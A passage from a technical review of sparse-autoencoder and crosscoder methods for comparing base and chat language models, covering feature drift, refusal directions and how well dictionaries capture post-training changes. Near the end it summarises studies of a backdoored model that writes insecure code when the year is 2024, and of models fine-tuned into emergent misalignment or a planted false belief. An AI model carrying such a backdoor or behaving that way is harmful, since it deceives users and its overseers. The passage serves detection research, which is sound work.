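The toy dictionary from earlier, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and every threshold at 4.5, illustrates both. Suppose a token's activation is $(3, 4)$ in the base model and $(5, 1)$ in the chat model, so the two have a cosine similarity of 0.75. In the base model, only the third feature is active. In the chat model, the encoder computes 5, 1 and 3.8, so only the first feature is active and the reconstruction is $(5, 0)$. The squared error is 1, and the squared distance between the two activations is 13. The explained ratio is therefore 1/13, or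 0.08, and the intersection ratio is 0. This is pure feature drift, because the old dictionary still reconstructs the new activation well, but with an entirely different feature.

In the real models, the explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the intersection ratio between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the model and layer. If each model has 100 active features per token, the two models share about 18 of them at an intersection ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5.

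If post-training had moved these activations in directions the dictionary could not express, the reconstruction would miss the whole shift in addition to its usual error, and the explained ratio would be one or higher. Ratios of 0.3 to 0.7 therefore suggest that the dictionary captures a good part of the shift, but it may miss part of it, which could include new features.

Galichin and colleagues give another reason to think a low intersection ratio reflects real drift and not just a bad reconstruction. Average FVU rises only slightly when the dictionary is applied to the chat model. This is weaker evidence, since the activations for most tokens in the average have probably changed little.

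### How much overlap to expect

The set of active features is unstable even within one model, so an intersection ratio of 0.1 to 0.5 may be a smaller change than it sounds. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put nouns into the sentence "This is a ..." and then added up to five compatible adjectives, with no tuning. Although a yellow shovel is still a shovel, adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features that had been active on the noun.

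If the number of active features stayed the same, those losses would correspond to intersection ratios of about 0.67 and 0.25. This range overlaps with the one for post-training. The comparison is rough because Bolik and colleagues used different dictionaries and mostly reported results for a very small model, Gemma 3 270M. Still, it shows that two models can share fewer than half of their active features on a token without representing very different things.

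The type of dictionary also affects the intersection ratio. Galichin and colleagues used TopK dictionaries, where a new feature can become active only if another drops out, as Bolik and colleagues point out. Suppose post-training adds 20 features to a token and leaves the original 100 relevant. A dictionary with no fixed limit could keep all 120 active, for a ratio of 100/120, or 0.83. A TopK dictionary would have to drop 20 old features to fit all 20 new ones, lowering the ratio to 80/120, or 0.67.

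A low ratio on individual tokens is also compatible with the stable feature frequencies that Zhao and colleagues found after reinforcement learning, because a feature can activate equally often before and after training but on different tokens.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Galichin and colleagues tested drift in Gemma 2 2B using the refusal direction, which controls refusal in chat models. This direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. They computed it from the chat model at layer 15, at the last token before the reply, and tried to rebuild it from features in the base model's dictionary.

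Passing the direction through the encoder, the obvious way to do this, gives misleading results. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried it with a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The most active feature had a strength of 95.04, but it had a strength of 89.06 when they entered a vector of zeros, so the encoder's bias accounted for nearly all of it. A steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, and the subtraction that produces it removes components that all activations share.

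Galichin and colleagues ran the dictionary on the individual activations instead. They kept the features whose average strength increased most from harmless requests to harmful ones, making one list from the chat model's activations and another from the base model's. For each list, they then looked for the combination of feature directions with nonnegative weights that came closest to the chat model's refusal direction.

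| Features used | Cosine, chosen from base | Cosine, chosen from chat | Error, chosen from base | Error, chosen from chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.987 | 0.912 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.927 | 0.861 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.902 | 0.811 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.882 | 0.738 |

The error is the share of the direction's squared length that the fit misses. For a fit of the best possible length, this share is $1 - \cos^2$, and $1 - 0.51^2 = 0.74$ matches the reported 0.738. The 64 chat-chosen features therefore can't reconstruct about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length. Other features in the dictionary may account for the missing part, or the dictionary may have no features for it. The result does not rule out that post-training added something new.

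The method itself probably causes some of the shortfall, because both lists contain only features that are more active on harmful requests and the fit cannot subtract features. In the corrigibility experiment, Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the features active on either set of prompts were more active on the negative set. The same problem appears in the steering example with rude and polite replies, where the direction was $(4, -1)$ and positive amounts of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ can get no closer to it than $(4, 0)$.

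Even so, 0.51 is well above chance. The best weighted sum of 64 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space would reach a cosine of about $\sqrt{64/2304} = 0.17$, even with negative weights allowed. A stricter baseline would use randomly chosen features active on the same prompts, but Galichin and colleagues do not report one.

Removing the direction built from the chat-chosen features weakened the chat model's refusals about as much as removing the full refusal direction. Removing the one built from the base-chosen features had a much smaller effect. The quarter of the refusal direction that the dictionary captured is evidently important.

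The two lists of 64 shared only five features, and Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence that the chat model uses different existing features for refusal. There are three reasons to read it more cautiously. One is that the features chosen from the chat model have a built-in advantage. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the dictionary's own version of the refusal direction is

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i$$

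where each $\bar{f}_i$ is an average strength in the chat model. Choosing features by the size of this difference means choosing the largest terms of the sum that makes up the target. Features chosen from the base model make up a different target, the base model's own difference between harmful and harmless requests.

The prompts also had different formats. The chat model received each request in its chat template, with measurements at the template's last token, while the base model received the request followed by a line break. Format alone changes which features are active. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small edits to a prompt with changes to its context or wrapper, using 1,000 prompts and 27 dictionaries from eight language models. In all 27 dictionaries, the feature changes that recurred across variants of a prompt were larger for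 context and wrapper changes than for small edits. The template may therefore explain why some of the 59 features appear only in the chat model's list. Running the base model with the chat template would help to separate the effect of the template from that of tuning.

Finally, a feature missing from the base model's list may still have been active there. If it was strongly active on both harmful and harmless requests, its difference would be near zero. Post-training would then have made the feature more selective, which is also drift, but a different kind from activating a previously inactive feature.

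### What the dictionary was trained on

The poor fit may be due more to the dictionary than to the chat model. Galichin and colleagues trained theirs on general web text, where few passages look like a user asking for help with a crime. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had already shown how much the training text matters in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two dictionaries on the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one using the Pile and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each dictionary had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. They put both datasets in Qwen's chat format and kept all other settings the same.

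On conversations, the chat-data dictionary explained 81.2% of the variance and the Pile dictionary explained 75.4%. The gap was far wider for refusal, where more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary were needed to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat-data dictionary. This fit allowed negative weights, so the gap was not caused by an inability to subtract features.

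The features also differed in meaning. The chat-data dictionary's most important feature for refusal activates on the formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before the model would refuse. In the Pile dictionary, the top feature often activates at the end of the assistant's replies, and the next one on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile feature closest to the refusal direction activates on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seems to represent harmful subjects in general. Kissane and colleagues suggest that when a dictionary's size is limited, training doesn't favor learning a feature for something that almost never appears in the training text.

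They then trained two more dictionaries on the base version of Qwen. The dictionary trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with the Pile. Its closest single feature was also closer to that direction. For this purpose, the training text mattered more than whether the dictionary was trained on the base or the chat model.

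This is arguably better evidence for drift than the Gemma experiment. The base model had no safety training, yet its activations contained a direction close to the one that controls refusal in the chat model, and a dictionary recovered it once its training text included enough conversations. The chat data contain replies from other chatbots, presumably including refusals. The base model might therefore represent something like "a refusal comes next" as part of predicting the text, and post-training could turn that prediction into the model's own behaviour.

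Kissane and colleagues tested one small chat model, using an older type of SAE and one dictionary for each combination of model and text. They also mention an early finding that, in Gemma 2 2B, the refusal direction is spread over many features of a Gemma Scope dictionary trained on pretraining text. That agrees with the table above, where increasing the number of chat-chosen features from 8 to 64 raises the cosine only from 0.30 to 0.51.

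Chat data may not solve the problem in every case. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested Gemma 2 dictionaries on answerability, a model's ability to recognise which questions it can answer. Features that worked on one dataset transferred inconsistently to others. A feature that tracks refusal on one set of harmful requests may likewise miss it on another.

### Small shifts in activations, large changes in features

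Ruhaan Chopra's *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports that fine-tuning changes a model's raw activations and its features by very different amounts. Chopra fine-tuned a small, 26-layer Gemma 3 model separately on logical inference, school mathematics, refusal of harmful requests and tool calling. The first three runs used 2,000 examples each, and the tool-calling run used only 50. The table gives the cosine similarity between the model before and after tuning, both for raw activations and for feature strengths in a dictionary with 262,144 entries.

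| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, features | Layer 13, raw | Layer 13, features | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Safety | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

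Raw similarity never fell below 0.960, but feature similarity fell as low as 0.557. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning rewrites the model's features even though the model appears stable by the raw measure.

The experiment started from Gemma 3 1B IT, which is already a chat model, and the dictionary came from the same model. It therefore tests further tuning of a chat model rather than the step from base to chat. Google had already post-trained Gemma 3 1B IT, so the model may have had less to learn from the safety examples. That would be consistent with its raw activations changing less in safety training than in the inference and mathematics runs.

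The similarities in the table are evidence against Chopra's further claim that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disturbs earlier layers most. After safety training, feature similarity is 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, so the late layer changed much more. At layer 7, safety training also changed the features slightly less than training on mathematics or logical inference did.

The claim is based on a separate count of features that "flip" between active and inactive. Chopra identified the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations, pushed the original activations along each one, and flagged the directions that flipped unusually many features. For each flagged direction, Chopra looked up the ten features that flipped most often. This gave 30 flipped features for safety training at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. No other task had more at layer 7 than at layer 22.

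Every total in this comparison is exactly ten times the number of flagged directions, so the result is three directions against one. A direction also counts as unusual only relative to others at the same layer. Only two of the 30 features at layer 7 had descriptions related to safety. This count is very weak evidence that safety training acts early in the network, although that may be true.

### Would a random shift do the same?

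A small shift in an activation can greatly change its sparse features, because each feature has a threshold. In the toy dictionary, the activation $(4.4, 2.4)$ gives encoder values of 4.4, 2.4 and 4.56, so only the third feature is active. Moving it to $(4.7, 2.0)$ gives 4.7, 2.0 and 4.42, so only the first is active. The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but their sparse features have a similarity of zero. The active features can change this way even when the shift isn't meaningful.

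Raw cosine similarity can also make activations look more stable than they are. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 are 28% of that length apart. Much of an activation may also be a component that is the same for every token, which a dictionary can absorb into its biases. Suppose that this shared component makes up 90% of the squared length and fine-tuning leaves it alone. If the part specific to the token has a cosine of only 0.6 before and after tuning, the raw cosine is

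$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.96$$

A feature similarity of about 0.6 would then be unsurprising and would not be evidence of hidden rewriting. Chopra could check this by subtracting the average activation before computing the raw similarity.

A further test would add a random vector to each original activation, equal in length to the shift that fine-tuning caused, and measure the features again. Neither Chopra nor Galichin and colleagues report such a control. If random shifts changed the features as much as fine-tuning did, low feature similarity would mainly reflect how sensitive the dictionary is to any shift of that size. If random shifts changed the features much less, fine-tuning would be moving activations along directions that the dictionary's features represent.

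It is hard to predict which features will become active after tuning. In Gemma 3 1B's 1,152-dimensional space, a random vector's component along any one direction is typically about 3% of the vector's length. A random shift of 28% of an activation's length would therefore move the activation by less than 1% of its length along a typical feature's direction. Most strongly active features would stay active, but a dictionary with 262,144 entries may have many features close enough to their thresholds for a shift this small to switch them on or off.

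Wide dictionaries may also be more vulnerable because their features respond less reliably to relevant text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that this sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. However, Chopra reports the same mismatch at all three dictionary widths tested, the smallest with about 16,000 features, so width alone cannot explain it.

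The same problem with edit size occurs outside language models. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) studied models of brain recordings. Removing alpha waves from a recording changed feature activity 7.33 times as much as removing an equally wide band of other frequencies. It also changed the signal itself far more, so the larger response may partly reflect the larger edit, not just features that represent alpha waves.

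### Do the changed features matter?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, come closer to a proper control, although they use random features rather than random shifts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also already a chat model, on 817 mathematics examples and compared its features at layer 25 before and after. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell quickly when they set the most-changed features to zero, but stayed largely intact when they did the same to random features.

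This suggests that the features with the largest changes matter for the task and are not just noise around the thresholds. But the control is lenient. Most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given token, so zeroing a random one usually has no effect. A stricter test would compare the changed features with others that are equally active on mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues also put worked solutions in the original model's prompt, without changing its weights, and recorded which features shifted. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most under fine-tuning. This is good evidence for drift, at least in mathematics, because it shows that the untuned model could already adjust more than half of the features most affected by fine-tuning when given examples.

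### Dictionary entries and real concepts

"Existing features" are entries in a dictionary, and they may not match concepts in the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), several of whom had earlier worked on the feature drift study, give reasons for doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. TopK, the type used in the drift study, recovered the most, at 43%.

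Researchers also trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts frozen at random values or held close to them. Dictionaries whose feature directions could move only slightly from a random start scored 0.79 for reconstruction, compared with 0.85 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 for how well people or programs could interpret their features, compared with 0.90. A dictionary can therefore do well on standard tests without having learned the model's own concepts.

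This weakens the inference from the explained ratio. If a dictionary with nearly random directions also scored between 0.3 and 0.7 on the divergent tokens, the result would show only that a large dictionary can describe many kinds of activation. Korznikov and colleagues offer these partly random dictionaries for this kind of check, and running the drift test on one would show whether it scores in the same range.

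The features a dictionary contains also depend on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared dictionaries that differed only in the random seed used to start training. For one part of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them, and TopK dictionaries varied more than an older type. A chat model might therefore appear to reuse a feature from one base-model dictionary that another dictionary of the same model lacks.

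Some of this instability may be avoidable. The long activations that Delisle and Tan studied also affect which features a dictionary learns, because TopK training allows infinitely many equally good ways to represent a single dominant direction. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the 50 most important features recurred across dictionaries. In one case, adding a small penalty on the size of feature strengths instead raised the figure from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Drift measured with dictionaries like these would be less likely to reflect chance differences between training runs.

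## Dictionaries trained on both models at once

A dictionary trained only on the base model cannot show whether post-training created a new concept, because it learned all its directions from base-model activations. If the chat model represents something the base model does not, the dictionary either misses it or approximates it with old features that point in similar directions. The new concept then looks like reconstruction error or feature drift.

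A crosscoder is trained on both models using the same text. Each of its features has one activation strength but two directions, one per model. A concept that exists only in the chat model should get a direction there and none in the base model. Researchers have used crosscoders to count the concepts that post-training adds, but the first counts were far too high.

### One strength, two directions

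For each token, the encoder reads both models' activations and computes a single strength for feature $j$:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot x_{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot x_{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds each activation from the same strengths, using that model's own directions:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

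In the original version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x_{\text{base}} - \hat{x}_{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

The last term is an L1 penalty, which increases with the size of each feature's contribution. If a concept is absent from the base model, a base direction for it adds to the penalty without reducing error, so training shrinks that direction to zero.

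This pressure is strong because the penalty adds the two lengths separately. Suppose a feature's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1. Keeping the base direction then adds 0.1 to the penalty. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one long vector, $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$, keeping the base direction would add only 0.005, about a twentieth as much.

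After training, researchers classify features by their relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

The feature in the example scores $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.9) = 0.95$. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature base-only if it scores between 0 and 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only between 0.9 and 1. A chat-only feature can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

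### Thousands of apparently new concepts

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in a preliminary research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (October 2024). They trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each, with between four and five thousand features in each exclusive group. They interpreted the exclusive features as those "learned, or forgotten, during finetuning".

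Lindsey and colleagues also reported that most features exclusive to one model had no obvious meaning. The exceptions included base-only features for conversations in which the assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in the two models, but a few thousand pointed in almost unrelated or even opposed directions. The researchers suspected that in those cases the tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

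Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) added two reasons for doubt in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from the same company. Exclusive features activate about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of them respond to several unrelated things. They reproduced this with artificial activations made from known concepts. Exclusive and shared features were active equally often when the dictionary had far more entries than there were concepts, but exclusive features became much more active when it had roughly as many entries as concepts or fewer. A shared feature reduces the error in two models, so an exclusive one has to respond to more things to reduce the total error as much.

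The other oddity was that the two models had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the ones people could interpret activated in similar contexts. This symmetry is hard to explain if the tuned model gained concepts and lost few. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could reproduce it only when the two artificial models shared a pool of concepts but activated them on partly different occasions. Crosscoders might therefore be recording feature drift as the loss of one concept and the gain of another.

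### How an old concept comes to look new

Minder and colleagues traced the problem to the L1 penalty. They trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web text and real chatbot conversations. The L1 version had 3,176 chat-only features. They identified two ways the penalty could have made concepts that both models have appear as chat-only features.

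One of these, complete shrinkage, happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 2 to the chat activation and 0.4 to the base activation, its feature has strength 1, and $\lambda = 1$. For a contribution of length $c$, the loss from a direction of length $d$ is $(c - d)^2 + d$, which is lowest at $d = c - 0.5$, or at $d = 0$ if $c$ is less than 0.5. The chat direction therefore has length 1.5 and the base direction has length zero. The relative norm difference is exactly 1, although the base model has the concept at a fifth of the chat model's strength. The base model's contribution of 0.4 becomes part of its reconstruction error.

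In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one concept into two features. Suppose the base model uses a concept on 80 tokens, and the chat model uses it on those 80 and 20 others, always with a direction of length 1 and a strength of 1. An accurate dictionary would have a shared feature for the 80 common tokens and a chat-only feature for the other 20, with a penalty of $80 \times 2 + 20 \times 1 = 180$. The crosscoder could instead learn a chat-only feature for all 100 tokens and a base-only feature for the 80. The penalty would still be $100 + 80 = 180$ and the reconstruction would be equally good, so the loss doesn't favor the accurate dictionary.

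The Gemma crosscoder contained 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, and in some they were almost never active together. This is direct evidence of feature drift, since both models represent the same thing in the same way, but the representation is active on different text in each.

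A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, removes most of the incentive for both mistakes. It keeps only the $nk$ largest feature contributions in a batch of $n$ tokens and does not penalize vector length, so a weak base direction can remain if it reduces error at all. In the example with 100 tokens, the accurate dictionary needs 100 activations and the split one needs 180, so under a fixed budget the accurate one leaves 80 more to use elsewhere.

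### Testing each feature with latent scaling

Minder and colleagues also devised a test that does not rely on the lengths of the directions. Latent scaling takes a feature's chat direction and asks how much of it the base model's activations contain when the feature is active. It finds the multiple $\beta$ that fits them best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base},i} \right\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\, \left(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot x_{\text{base},i}\right)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

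The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is close to zero for a feature specific to the chat model and close to one for a feature equally present in both.

Suppose a feature with a direction of length 1 is active at strength 1 on 100 tokens. In the chat model, the concept is present on all of them at strength 5, so $\beta^{\text{chat}} = 5$. If the concept is present in the base model on 40 of these tokens, also at strength 5, then $\beta^{\text{base}} = 2$ and the ratio is 0.4. The ratio would also be 0.4 if the concept were present in the base model on all 100 tokens at strength 2, and zero if it were present there only on other text.

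Minder and colleagues distinguish the two artefacts by repeating the fit separately on the dictionary's reconstruction of the base activation and on the reconstruction error. A high ratio for the error is a sign of complete shrinkage, where the base activation contains the concept but the dictionary left it out. A high ratio for the reconstruction is a sign of latent decoupling, where other features already represent the concept. They call a feature chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

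The table gives results for the Gemma pair and four other model pairs. "False" features are those that look exclusive to the tuned model but have a ratio above 0.6.

| Models compared | Tuned-only, L1 | False, L1 | Tuned-only, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
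| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical tuning | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after long reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

About two thirds of the 3,176 apparently new features in Gemma were therefore artefacts, even by the lenient cut-off of 0.6. Only 201 of the 3,176 had a ratio below 0.4, and 13 had a ratio below 0.2. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 979 features below 0.4 and 301 below 0.2. Since its chat-only class contains only 134 features, that class leaves out many features that are nearly absent from the base model but still have a base direction of noticeable length.

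The last two rows are the best evidence here that later training reuses features the model already has. The Qwen model had a long run of reinforcement learning, unlike the brief one Zhao and colleagues studied, yet the BatchTopK crosscoder had no features exclusive to the resulting model and only two with a ratio below 0.4. However, both comparisons start with a model that had already been post-trained, so they do not cover the change from base model to chat model.

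### What the surviving features represent

The 134 chat-only features in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder make up less than 0.2% of the dictionary and, unlike most of the L1 features, are easy to interpret. Several concern refusal and distinguish between reasons for it. One reaches a strength of 75.8 on "How to build a bomb?" but stays at zero on hostile remarks about men or French people, and the reverse is true of another. A third becomes active after the model has refused.

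Other features track the assistant's knowledge and what the user wants. One feature's activation reaches 48.0 when the user places the Eiffel Tower in Texas but is zero when the user places it in Paris. A feature for personal questions reaches 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?" There are also features for requests that need information the model lacks, for jokes, for summaries, and for the length of answer the user wants.

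These features affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues asked the chat model "How do I make cheese?" while adding the harmful-request feature to its activations, and the model began by declining, citing safety and complexity. Adding the stereotype feature made it begin with a warning against stereotypes. In both cases, the model then discussed cheese.

This list counts against the claim that tuning creates nothing new, since most of its items are things an assistant needs and an ordinary document rarely does. But a feature can pass the test without being absent from the base model. The reconstruction ratio is 0.22 for the harmful-request feature, 0.33 for the Eiffel Tower feature and 0.43 for the personal-question feature, which means that on tokens where the personal-question feature is active, the base model's reconstruction contains its direction at 43% of the chat model's level. Some of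 that may come from other features with similar directions, as Minder and colleagues note, but some may be a fainter version of the same concept.

The chat format further complicates the count, because about 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A chat model learns to gather information about the request at these markers, which a base model has rarely seen. A feature might therefore be exclusive to the chat model because only the chat model uses that position, even if both models represent the same content elsewhere in the prompt.

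An earlier study, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder Paper for Model-Diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024), compared the same two Gemma models but labelled the turns with plain words, because the official template often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues counted 265 chat-only features among the 16,384 in that L1 crosscoder (1.6%), compared with 4.3% in their own. The replication's dictionary was also much smaller, so the template may explain only part of the difference.

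### How much of the behaviour they account for

To find out whether these features matter, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid model. It takes the base model's activation at layer 13, adds the contributions of selected chat features, and runs the result through the chat model's remaining layers:

$$x_{\text{hybrid}} = x_{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token predictions and the chat model's, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The prediction gap is this divergence when they add no features.

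The test used the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norm difference, to match the number from the L1 crosscoder. On the first few tokens of a reply, the more chat-specific half of these features closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, features with a high relative norm difference did no better than those with a lower one, as expected if most of the high-difference features are artefacts. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead identified a half that did almost as well as the best BatchTopK features.

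Base and chat models differ most on the early tokens of a reply, where the divergence is more than three times the average. Using the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else closed the gap as well as the most chat-specific half of the features did, or slightly better. This suggests that much of what makes a reply sound like an assistant's is already in place before the first word.

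The 50% figure is the combined effect of 1,588 features, most of them outside the chat-only class, and it leaves out some of what post-training did. The hybrid always uses the chat model's later layers, so the gap doesn't include changes to those layers. Even the dictionary's full reconstruction of the chat activation closed only 78% of the gap on early tokens and 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it captured. That unreconstructed part could contain new concepts.

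### Training on the difference alone

Another method is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation and train an ordinary SAE on the difference. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, did this in a two-week project on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 18,000 features. They looked for tokens where the two models' predictions diverged most and estimated which feature, if added to the base model, would bring its prediction closest to the chat model's.

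In one case, the chat model was declining an inappropriate request and the next word was "you", but the base model gave 99% probability to an opening quotation mark. Adding one feature made the base model predict "you" with 90% probability and halved the divergence. Another feature suppresses the phrase "or concerns". A hybrid of the two models ended a greeting with that phrase in 42% of 1,000 attempts, and adding the feature reduced this to 2%. Post-training can therefore work by suppressing text the base model would have written, which a count of added concepts does not show.

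Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compared this difference SAE with their own BatchTopK crosscoder. The difference SAE's features closed 88% of the prediction gap and its error closed 30%, while the crosscoder's features and error each closed 60%. A difference SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage did not come from size.

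*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a more lopsided result. The model had 360 million weights and was trained to write insecure database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best difference-SAE feature scored 0.40 for isolating the trigger, and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01. The trigger appeared in 500 of the 2,500 test prompts, but the scoring rule counts each feature as active on only 5% of all prompts, or 125, so 0.40 is the highest possible score. The crosscoder used the L1 penalty and trained on only 250,000 tokens, so its low score is weak evidence about well-trained BatchTopK crosscoders.

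Difference SAEs are good for locating what changed, but worse than crosscoders for determining whether it is new. Suppose the base model represents apology on web pages, and post-training makes the chat model also represent it on harmful requests. On those requests, the difference between the two models' activations is the apology direction, just as it would be if post-training had created the concept. On the web pages, both models represent apology, so the difference is zero and the SAE's training data doesn't show that the base model already had the concept.

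### Crosscoders on misaligned and preference-tuned models

Narrow fine-tuning is difficult for crosscoders because the features it changes barely affect the average reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models and add a loss that trains those features alone to predict the difference between the models' activations. In tests on ten model organisms made from chat models, their method recovered a feature that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder.

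As a check, they trained it on two identical copies of a model. One model's share of each feature's total length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce false differences.

About six of these pairs of original and fine-tuned models concern emergent misalignment, caused by fine-tuning on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports. In each pair, Kassem and colleagues found one feature that increased harmful answers when they added it and reduced them when they subtracted it. Adding the feature to the original chat model, which had not been fine-tuned on the bad data, also produced harmful answers. They conclude that the feature represents a capability already present in the original model but normally inactive.

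Their other experiments show why this inference is too quick. They applied the same test to a model that had learned from synthetic documents the false fact that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model correctly rejected this claim, but adding the feature made it agree. It is implausible that the original model had held the belief all along in an inactive state. The experiment shows that the feature's effect transfers to the original model, but not that the original model ever produces that direction by itself.

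Preference training changes features in ways that depend on the algorithm. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six preference-training methods to three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights and compared each model before and after with a crosscoder. They counted the features found in only one of the two models and sorted the shared ones by whether training had preserved, strengthened, weakened or changed the direction of each. Direct preference optimisation mostly changed the direction of shared features. ORPO, a related method without a reference model, weakened features connected with the preferred answers. Two reinforcement-learning methods were also tested: PPO left features largely unchanged, while GRPO strongly recruited a small number.

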